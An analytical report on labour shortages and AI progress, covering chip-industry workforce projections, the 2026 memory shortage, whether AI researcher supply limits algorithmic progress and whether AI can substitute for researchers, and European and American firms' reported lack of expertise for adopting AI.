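The Semiconductor Industry Association's best-known figure is that 67,000 American chip jobs risk going unfilled by 2030. To get it, Oxford Economics first estimated how many technical workers the industry would have to hire from 2023 to 2030: 85,000 for new jobs and 153,000 to replace people who leave. It then multiplied the openings in each occupation by a shortfall rate:

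technicians: 134,300 × 20% ≈ 26,400

engineers: 69,000 × 39% ≈ 27,300

computer scientists: 34,500 × 39% ≈ 13,400

(The results use unrounded rates.)

These rates describe the whole American economy, not chip companies specifically. For engineers, Oxford Economics compared job openings with the number of new graduates likely to fill them. It left out foreign graduates who would probably leave the country and assumed that 38% of the rest would work as engineers, the same share as in the past. If half of them did, the shortfall rate would drop from 39% to about 20%. Higher pay could cause this, but the calculation leaves out wages. It also doesn't count technicians whom companies hire straight from high school, although Oxford Economics acknowledges that this happens.

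The association also says that 58% of new chip jobs could go unfilled. It divides the projected gap of 67,000 by the 115,000 new jobs, but that gap covers all 238,000 technical openings, including replacements. As a share of those openings, the gap is 28%. The association used the projection to argue for federal training programmes and easier immigration for engineers.

Hiring since then has been weaker than the projection assumed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* (2026) reports that chip manufacturers employed 203,900 people in 2023, 204,100 in 2024 and 194,200 in 2025. At the 4.2% annual growth Oxford Economics expected for the industry, they would have employed about 221,000 in 2025. These figures leave out companies that only design chips. Falling employment also doesn't prove that engineers are easy to find, since Intel laid off thousands of people while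 TSMC was recruiting in Arizona. But much of the demand behind the 67,000 figure has not yet appeared.

McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* projected a shortfall of 59,000 to 146,000 workers by 2029, depending partly on how well federally supported programmes worked. SEMI's newer projection, based on a study with McKinsey, is higher, at 127,000 to 157,000 by 2030. In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports that the study starts from more than $390 billion of announced investment and estimates that the industry will need 189,000 additional workers, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. If companies postpone plants, as Intel and Micron have, they will postpone much of the hiring too.

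The newer study is more useful for its findings on individual occupations. It found that training programmes have increased the supply of technicians but have hardly helped with engineers, and that nearly three-quarters of the employers surveyed had significant difficulty hiring engineers. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026) reports that only about 3% of American engineering students go into the chip industry, while most choose better-paid work in software, including AI. About 133,000 students graduate in the relevant fields each year, so each additional percentage point entering the industry would add about 1,300 engineers a year. Chipmakers could probably attract some of these graduates by paying more, but the new hires would still need years of experience.

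### Why chips were scarce in 2026

The most severe shortage in 2026 was of memory, especially high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. He blames the physical limits of the company's production capacity, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Гендиректор SK Hynix прогнозує глобальний брак чипів щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), which relays a Reuters interview. He names skilled labour, along with land, electricity and water, as a factor that will decide where SK Hynix builds its next plant.

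The Korea Herald attributes the shortage to slow construction and cautious investment. A chipmaker can't build and equip a clean room in a few months, and converting an existing line to a newer chip can reduce output before it increases it. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix lost a combined 22 trillion won in 2023 after expanding too much during the pandemic, so they have good reason to fear another glut. Howell (2026) also raises this risk in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

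As a result, SEMI's Clark Tseng expects global capacity to make DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to grow by only about 4.8% a year through 2030. The supply of AI memory can grow faster for a while, because chipmakers can switch production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix devoted over 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2025. If the whole industry started from that share and doubled it in two years, while total capacity grew by 4.8% a year, HBM capacity would grow about 2.2-fold. Buyers of phones and laptops would bear much of the shortage, as homebuyers do in Abilene.

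More process engineers would help with part of the memory shortage, because experienced engineers could raise the yield of HBM sooner. HBM needs more wafers than ordinary memory and has a lower yield, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, names increasingly complex manufacturing as a limit on new capacity. But chipmakers often ask governments for help with training, so they have little reason to hide a lack of staff, and Kwak still blames physical capacity. Labour was therefore probably a minor cause of the shortage.

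It may matter slightly more for advanced processors. Huang says that land is the scarce resource in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants, and that construction workers are one of the constraints in Arizona.

### World output and the location of plants

A shortage of installers in Arizona delays chip production there, but it reduces world output only if TSMC can't make the same chips elsewhere. If TSMC has a building ready in Taiwan, it could send machines there that would otherwise be held for an American clean room.

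Even without that option, one late plant has a limited effect on the world total. Suppose a fab that should supply 5% of the world's AI chips is not yet running. If output is growing by 30% a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range for AI chips, the world reaches any given level of output a little over two months late. At 100% a year, the high end, the delay is less than one month. The missing fab would matter much more to American politicians who want chips made at home than to forecasters of AI capability.

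TSMC draws on the same engineers to start plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, so those it sends to Phoenix can't start a fab at home at the same time. A few hundred people were enough for the first Arizona plant. If leading-edge fabs in several countries are due to open in the same year, TSMC may have to stagger them, which would delay chips for AI developers everywhere. A war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would do far more damage, because other countries would lose access to both the plants there and the people who know how to start new ones.

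## Does the supply of AI researchers limit progress?

Leading AI laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and they can't do so forever. When hiring slows, algorithms will probably improve more slowly. Progress should slow less than hiring does, because research also depends on computers for experiments and increasingly on AI itself. But nobody has reliably measured how far either can replace missing researchers, and the best-known estimates contradict each other.

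### How researchers and computers improve algorithms

A researcher who wants to train models with less compute starts with an idea, writes the code and tests it on a small model. If the idea works, the laboratory tries it on larger models, because it may fail at that scale. This work needs people for ideas and judgement, and computers to run the tests. AI systems can now write much of the code and run some of the experiments.

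Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this process with a research production function:

improvement in algorithmic efficiency = θ × efficiency^φ × research effort^λ

Here θ and λ work as they do in *GATE*, but with research effort in place of money. λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each further gain of the same percentage takes more effort than the last.

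Research effort combines people with the compute used for experiments, and the effect of adding researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table's illustrative figures show research effort relative to a starting value of 1. They assume a laboratory that starts with staff and compute in balance, spends a third of its research budget on people, and keeps its compute fixed as the number of researchers changes.

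| Elasticity of substitution | Half the researchers | Twice as many | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is high, extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute by designing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more compute to run their experiments on.

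A low elasticity also makes a shortage of researchers more harmful. If the elasticity is zero, a laboratory that loses half its researchers loses half its research effort, because the remaining staff can't use the spare compute. But this holds only if staff and compute were in balance beforehand. If researchers were already waiting for compute, the laboratory could lose some of them with little effect on its research.

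The elasticity makes little difference for moderate changes in staff unless it is close to zero. It matters a great deal for forecasts in which AI supplies the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, and these companies did. The estimate is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

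But the laboratories may instead have bought the extra compute because their largest models were growing, so a realistic test of a new method took more compute every year. If a laboratory's research compute and its largest model both grow tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments at the old size, but only as many at the new size as it could previously run at the old one. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

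The data can't show which version is right. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research compute are even less reliable. Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year (90% and 10% of its research and development compute).

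Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates if the ratio stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be off, and the one near zero could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

The true elasticity probably lies between the two, because researchers learn a lot from small experiments but have to check some results at full scale. Many modellers use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which come from studies of labour and capital in the wider economy, not from AI laboratories.

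In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be inexpensive, and they propose it as a substitute for experiments that would give teams different amounts of each.

### How much do people contribute?

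A forecaster also needs to know how much of research effort comes from people. In a Cobb-Douglas function, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, the exponent on labour measures this. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) sets the exponent at 0.8. At that value, 10% fewer researchers would produce about 8% less research.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 from national accounts, where it is the share of income that American research and development firms pay to employees. They then checked it against five decades of AI papers, patents, chess ratings and benchmark scores. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute and a constant number of researchers, computing power that doubles every two years would double research output every ten years, which is about how fast papers and patents grew.

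The long-run fit is reasonable, but the 0.8 is weak evidence about a leading AI laboratory in 2026. The research firms in the national accounts work in every field of science, and most spend far less on computers than OpenAI does. Douglas and Verstyuk also count all American computer scientists and systems analysts as AI labour. Benchmark scores doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers did, perhaps because AI's share of all computing power was rising.

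Research on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, depends more on equipment than most science does. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021, which were tiny by current standards. They conclude that a firm doing deep learning research even at this scale would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering.

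Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour's exponent in a Cobb-Douglas production function is also a third, 10% fewer researchers would reduce research effort by only about 3.5%, with other inputs held constant.

AI researchers used to worry more about talent than about compute. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 of them for its *Compute Survey 2022*, in June and July of that year, before the release of ChatGPT. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects to pursue. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and today's leading laboratories are far more like them than like the average respondent.

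### What slower hiring would do

Cunningham and colleagues turn these shares into a growth rate. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, the last dollar spent on researchers should add as much as the last dollar spent on compute. The growth of research effort is then the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending:

growth in research effort = Σ (share of spending × growth of input)

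The inputs to AI research are human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI that helps with the research. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly, since these companies were also hiring people to sell and support their products.

Suppose labour takes a third of spending and compute the rest. Compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI chips, while headcount growth falls from 2-fold to 1.2-fold. Using natural logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into a steady rate:

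before: ⅓ × ln 2 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.03

after: ⅓ × ln 1.2 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 ≈ 0.86

Growth in research effort falls by about 17%. Effort still grows 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, even though the laboratories have almost stopped expanding by their own standards.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that over the long run algorithmic efficiency has grown at about the same rate as research effort, so if research effort grew 17% more slowly, efficiency would eventually do the same. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would instead grow 2.5-fold a year. Physical compute would still grow 3.3-fold a year, so effective compute would grow only 8% more slowly. A capability that was four years away would arrive about four months late.

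Four months is probably an overestimate for a slowdown that begins now, because the shortfall takes time to build. After one year, the laboratories have 40% fewer staff than they would have had, but research effort is only 16% lower.

The result depends heavily on labour's share of spending. Growth in research effort would fall by 9% if that share is 0.2, and by about half if it is the 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk use. Labour's share may have dropped since 2024 as laboratories spent more on compute. But if compute is a poor substitute for people, researchers will become more of a bottleneck each year that compute grows faster than their number, and a calculation with fixed shares will understate the effect of a shortage.

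### Can hiring keep its pace after 2030?

Benjamin Todd expects research hiring to slow in the early 2030s. He makes the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. (80,000 Hours is a careers organisation, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people.)

Todd observes that each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress takes an exponentially growing research workforce. So far AI has had one. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. If the workforce has to double every one to three years, laboratories will eventually run out of suitable people. He thinks they can easily keep up the pace until 2030 but probably not for long afterwards,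 unless AI can do the research by then.

Doubling times of one and three years lead to very different headcounts. If OpenAI's staff doubled every three years from March 2025, it would have about 30,000 people in 2035, which is normal for a large technology company. If it doubled every year, it would have about 3 million, more than twenty times the 133,000 students who graduate each year in the fields American chipmakers recruit from. Hiring at the faster pace would have to slow before 2035, but at the slower pace the supply of people might not be a serious limit until much later.

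High pay can also draw more people into AI research. Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can move into the field faster than a school leaver can become an electrician, so a shortage of researchers is unlikely to stop progress suddenly.

The quality of recruits may limit progress before their number does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. If a few hundred people with exceptional judgement produce most of the important ideas, laboratories could double their staff without doubling their effective research effort, and headcount figures would not show this.

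Todd is more worried that growth in compute will slow at the same time. He thinks limits on chipmaking equipment could hold it to about 50% a year from 2029. If the research workforce also grew much more slowly, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

The spending-weighted formula gives a similar answer. With compute growing 1.5-fold a year and headcount 1.2-fold, research effort grows at about a third of its former rate, so two years of algorithmic progress would take about six. Most of the slowdown comes from compute, because the fall in its annual growth from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold would by itself halve the growth of research effort. Slower hiring then cuts the remaining growth by a third.

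Slower hiring therefore reduces progress by about twice as large a percentage when compute is growing slowly. If shortages of electricians or chip engineers slowed the growth of compute, laboratories would have to rely more on researchers, so a shortage of researchers would matter more.

### Can AI do the research instead?

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI already does a lot of research work. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an internal survey, its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's survey figure for coding productivity rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. It also reports that OpenAI says its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research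 compute used to run coding AI grew 100-fold in six months.

None of this is an independent measurement of research progress. Both companies sell the systems they describe, and extra lines of code don't always lead to better models. Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. A METR trial with experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down, and in a later METR survey technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in how much its researchers use AI, and doesn't measure how much the AI helps them.

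Anthropic has made a more careful attempt to measure automation. Its staff sorted the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. But as Tadepalli notes, the company published only the overall shares. Without the list of tasks and the individual ratings, outsiders can't check the result or see which kinds of researchers are still scarce.

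#### Would AI research sustain itself?

If AI could speed up its own development fast enough, progress could accelerate even without additional researchers or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which increases research effort, and the extra effort produces still better algorithms. Progress accelerates only if each round yields more than the last.

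The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Research effort has had to triple for efficiency to triple, so a seven-point gain must at least triple research effort for the feedback loop between AI capability and research to sustain itself. This requires at least about 15% more research effort per point, continuously compounded.

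Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still close to nothing. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point is:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9%

This is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures the effect on people's work, which is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of a third and AI helps only by making people more productive, the percentage drops to about 3%.

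However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the surveys are right that coding productivity went from 1.25 to 4 times its original level in seven months, the gain per point would have passed 15% unless Claude's score rose by more than about 7.5 points in that time. This applies only to coding. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

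Tadepalli's result is less clear-cut. His model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute, and both have to improve quickly. If AI can't do some tasks, the rest of the research has to wait for people to do them. If AI can do every task but needs too much compute for each, a laboratory can't run enough copies. He expresses each requirement as a ratio that has to exceed 1, and gets 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency.

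Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, since he chose the ranges to span published estimates that disagree widely. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a compute shortage could stop an acceleration that occurs in the simulations.

#### Covering a hiring gap

AI can relieve a shortage of researchers without causing self-sustaining acceleration. In the hiring example, headcount grows 1.2-fold a year instead of 2-fold. To offset this, AI would have to make each researcher about 1.67 times as productive each year as the year before. A one-time fourfold productivity gain would offset 2.7 years of slower hiring, and a one-time gain of 1.4-fold to 2-fold would offset 8 to 16 months.

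Only gains that the forecast doesn't already include count towards this.

AI will also help with some shortages sooner than others. It improves fastest at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster. These gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of what the hardware can deliver can at most double in speed. The judgement needed to choose which large experiments deserve months of compute is harder to test and therefore harder to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite four attempts at autonomous research in which AI systems showed weaknesses both in this judgement and in carrying out the work. Laboratories may therefore soon have enough programming labour but still lack senior researchers.

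In Tadepalli's model, as in Davidson's, the tasks that AI can't do limit output. With half of all tasks automated, the limit on research effort is about six times what people could do alone, compared with eight times in Davidson's model. The limit is proportional to the number of human researchers, so a laboratory with 10% fewer researchers has a 10% lower limit.

Over the next few years, AI will probably make up for a moderate slowdown in hiring, because the productivity gain needed is modest even by the standards of the more cautious surveys. Todd's argument is about a decade of workforce growth, and it is much less certain that AI could replace that.

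### Moving researchers and adding researchers

When one laboratory hires a researcher from another, the total number of AI researchers doesn't change. Very high salaries can therefore be a sign of scarcity without doing much to relieve it. Higher pay increases the total only when it attracts people from other work, draws more students into the field or keeps researchers from leaving it.

Poaching between similar laboratories hardly changes their combined research effort. Suppose two laboratories have 100 researchers each and equal compute, and labour has a weight of one third in research effort. If one takes 20 researchers from the other, their combined effort falls by about 0.5%. The effort of the laboratory that lost them falls by about 7%. That could matter a great deal to its investors, but much less to a forecast of when someone will reach a given capability.

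Moving researchers to a laboratory with more compute can increase total research. If one of the two laboratories had four times as much compute as the other, moving 60 researchers there would raise the laboratories' combined effort by about 5%. This assumes that their discoveries add up, but laboratories that keep results secret repeat some of each other's work, so the real totals would be lower. A researcher who changes jobs may also help by bringing useful methods to the new laboratory.

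A professor who leaves a university for a company gains access to more compute but usually stops training doctoral students, so the field may have fewer new researchers later. Access to compute may not be why professors leave. In CSET's 2022 survey, academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their compute needs were growing faster than their access, but most didn't consider compute a major reason to leave.

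Migration changes the number of researchers in a country, but not necessarily in the world. If a higher visa fee keeps a researcher out of the United States and she does similar work in London or Beijing, American laboratories lose her but the world total stays the same. Total research effort falls if she has less compute there or has to take a job outside AI. A fee also affects a new graduate more than a well-known researcher, because a laboratory that pays someone a very high salary can easily cover the fee too. Visa restrictions could therefore harm the supply of future senior researchers more than the teams now building leading models.

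Ideas can spread between countries even when researchers can't move. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, in autumn 2024. By January 2025, DeepSeek had reproduced many of its results in China and published a fairly simple method. A country that loses researchers may fall behind in discovering such methods, but its laboratories can copy many of them within months if they have enough compute.

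## Do organisations lack the staff to put AI to use?

An employee can try a new AI model on the day of its release, but an employer usually needs months to build it into the firm's work, and some of the people it needs are scarce. Firms that have looked into AI often say they lack the expertise. Most European firms that don't use AI, however, have never considered it. Among European firms that do use it, old software and old routines seem to cause about as much trouble as missing specialists.

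### From a finished model to changed work

Suppose an insurer wants to use AI to settle claims for minor car damage. Its managers first have to find claims that are frequent and simple, and where mistakes cost little. Choosing them takes someone who understands both claims handling and what the model can do. Software engineers then connect the model to policy records, photographs and the payment system, parts of which may be decades old. Before the system goes live, experienced claims handlers compare its decisions on past claims with their own, and they keep checking a sample afterwards.

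The insurer also has to redesign the work. If the model prepares a claim in a minute but a handler still reads every page, the insurer saves little. Managers have to decide which claims can go through without a person, who is responsible for mistakes, and what the handlers will do with the time they save. They then have to train the staff in the new procedure.

Lawyers and privacy officers have to approve the use of customers' data. Even light use of AI can bring duties. European Commission guidance from November 2025 says that a company should warn staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT about risks such as invented facts. The EU has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, giving firms more time to find people who understand those rules.

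Most staff can learn to use a chatbot in days. Engineers who understand the old systems are scarce, as are senior employees who can tell a good decision from a plausible bad one. An insurer can hire an engineer, but nobody outside the company already knows its claims rules. The claims handlers who could best check the model are also the ones the insurer needs for difficult claims, and this kind of shortage never appears as a vacancy. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a non-representative survey of over 2,000 firms in 12 countries, reports that small firms name lack of time as an obstacle to using digital tools, along with maintenance costs and skills.

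### What European firms say

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). National statistics offices ask the others whether they have ever considered using it. Only firms that say yes are then given eight possible reasons for not using AI, and they can tick several. In the Luxembourg version, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), one of the reasons is "There is a lack of relevant expertise in the enterprise".

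About 70% of firms that had considered AI but were not using it ticked lack of expertise as a reason, while 54% ticked legal uncertainty and 18% said AI was not useful to them. These figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. Only 11.1% of firms were in this group, so those reporting a lack of expertise made up 7.8% of all firms. Another 69% neither used AI nor had ever considered it, and nobody asked them why.

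If every firm that reported a lack of expertise found the people it needed and adopted AI at once, the share of firms using AI would rise from 20% to almost 28%. The share rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. At that pace, removing the barrier would bring adoption forward by a little over a year. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of these firms also had legal or privacy concerns. But a firm where nobody understands AI may never consider it, so a lack of expertise could also explain some of the 69%.

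Reports of a lack of AI expertise are common in countries that use AI heavily. According to *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026), Denmark has the highest share of medium-sized firms reporting this problem, at 15.4%. It also has the highest share of firms using AI in the EU, at 42%. In Bulgaria, under 9% of firms use AI, and only 3.6% of all firms report a lack of expertise. This is probably because firms discover what expertise they lack when they try to adopt AI, and fewer Bulgarian firms have tried, rather than because Bulgaria has more AI specialists to spare than Denmark.

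The European Central Bank (ECB) asked a broader question in December 2025: "How would you assess the use of AI technologies in your firm?" *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) reports the answers of executives at 5,067 firms in 12 countries. About 33% of firms used AI very rarely or in pilot projects, 31% moderately and 7% significantly. The total of about 70% is far above Eurostat's 20%, partly because the ECB counts experiments and gives more weight to larger firms.

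The ECB then asked all firms except significant users of AI for their two main reasons for not using it, or not using it more. Lack of AI skills was the most common reason, at 25%. Privacy and ethical concerns and incompatibility with existing systems were each at 19%, and the view that AI would cost more than it was worth was at only 9%. The percentages for all six reasons add up to about 100 even though firms could name two, so they may be shares of all the reasons given rather than shares of firms. If so, up to half of the firms could have named lack of skills.

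A lack of skills was almost as common a complaint in the countries where AI is most widespread (24%) as in those where it is least widespread (27%). It therefore doesn't explain much of the gap between the Netherlands, where 85% of firms use AI, and Italy, where 52% do.

In a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized companies, 48% named a lack of expertise and 50% named high investment costs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. Cost ranked at the top of this list but at the bottom of the ECB's. The two results don't contradict each other, because a company can find AI expensive and still expect it to pay off.

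| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI | Share reporting a lack of skills or expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU business survey, 2025 | Firms with 10 or more employees | 20% | 70% of non-users that had considered AI; 7.8% of all firms |
| ECB, December 2025 | 5,067 firms in 12 euro area countries | 70%, including pilots | 25% (perhaps of reasons, not firms) |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Small and mid-sized EU companies | 42%, including automated management tools | 48% |

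### What American and large firms say

The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in rotation and publishes results every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% of them said they had used AI in the previous two weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so comparing these figures with earlier ones would exaggerate the growth.

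Over the winter the Bureau added more detailed questions, which about 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that most adopters use AI in only one to three business functions, usually including sales and marketing. The 18% of firms that use AI employ 32% of workers. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, so the results could be wrong if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other businesses.

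*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier round of detailed questions, in which firms that did not use AI most often said it did not apply to their business. This suggests weak demand rather than a shortage of staff. But the answers date from the winter of 2023–24, when AI could do much less, and an owner who knows little about AI may be wrong about whether it applies.

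Large companies have moved faster than smaller ones with AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that use AI regularly, so they are not typical of all businesses.

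### What "we lack expertise" can mean

Three firms could report in a survey that they lack AI staff, each for a different reason. One advertises for an AI engineer at the going rate and finds nobody for a year. Another wants an engineer but offers €50,000 when competitors pay €90,000. The third has no one who understands AI and has never looked for anyone, because its owner doubts that AI would save her much. Only the first firm faces a shortage as economists use the term, since the second is unwilling to pay the going rate and the third has little demand for the work.

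The European questions don't distinguish these cases because they cover what a firm lacks, but not whether it advertised a job, what pay it offered or how long the job stayed open. Data on pay and vacancies for people who install and manage AI systems would be better evidence, as relative pay was for engineers in the 1950s.

Among EU firms that had considered AI, the share that lacked expertise barely fell between 2024 and 2025, from 71% to 70%, while the share of all firms using AI rose by almost half. 9colonne's *Use of artificial intelligence in Italian businesses doubles in 2025* reports that use in Italy rose from 8.2% to 16.4% of firms over the same period, although over 60% of firms that had considered AI but not adopted it cited a lack of skills. Thousands of firms therefore found enough expertise or managed with less. If the number of specialists had stayed fixed, each would have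 had to serve many more firms to allow such growth.

Training could still fall behind. An analysis by the European Commission's research centre, described in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană*, found that only about a third of national school curricula cover AI skills and that adults have few short, flexible courses to choose from. Finland has run more than 2,000 practical sessions for small firms, in trades such as car repair and cleaning. Courses like these take much less time than an apprenticeship, so a country could relieve this shortage fairly quickly if it chose to.

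### Electric motors and the cost of reorganising

New technologies have often worked well for decades before they made firms much more productive. The best-known case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose quickly.

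A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organised. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of production.

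That required architects and electrical engineers who knew how to design such factories, and at first few did. The delay was also due to the initially high price of electricity and to owners having little reason to abandon buildings that still worked. A firm that adopts AI seldom needs a new building, so this last part of the delay may be much shorter. Old software could delay adoption instead. In the ECB survey, large firms cited incompatible systems more often than smaller ones did (23% against 17%).

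*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why such a period can look like failure. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves 10 of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls by 10% while the number of employees stays the same, so measured productivity falls too. The firm is also producing valuable new procedures and trained staff, but accountants don't count these as output. Measured productivity rises when the new procedures start to increase output, so its curve over time looks like a J. With the hidden investment that accompanies computers and software included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

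Recent results fit this account, though they fit others too. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, even though more organisations were scaling AI. Respondents at the roughly 6% of organisations with the largest gains were more likely to say their organisation had redesigned its work. Most organisations may still be at the bottom of the J, or AI may be less useful to them than they hoped.

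European evidence on whether AI raises productivity is mixed. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds a positive link between AI adoption and output per worker. In the ECB survey, Ferrando and colleagues find no significant difference in average productivity between AI users and non-users, although users in information technology and research report higher productivity. They also cite a French study in which firms that developed their own AI were more productive, while firms that relied on outside suppliers were not. Firms may need skilled staff for AI to raise their productivity. But well-run firms also tend to have skilled staff, and would probably be more productive than other firms even without AI.

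### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate four stages that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. The last stage can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change.

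They expect the delay to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't tell from a benchmark score how an AI system will fail with its own patients, so it has to start with a limited trial, watch for errors and expand slowly, as developers of self-driving cars have done. A more capable model helps, but it doesn't remove the need for this experience, which regulators often require.

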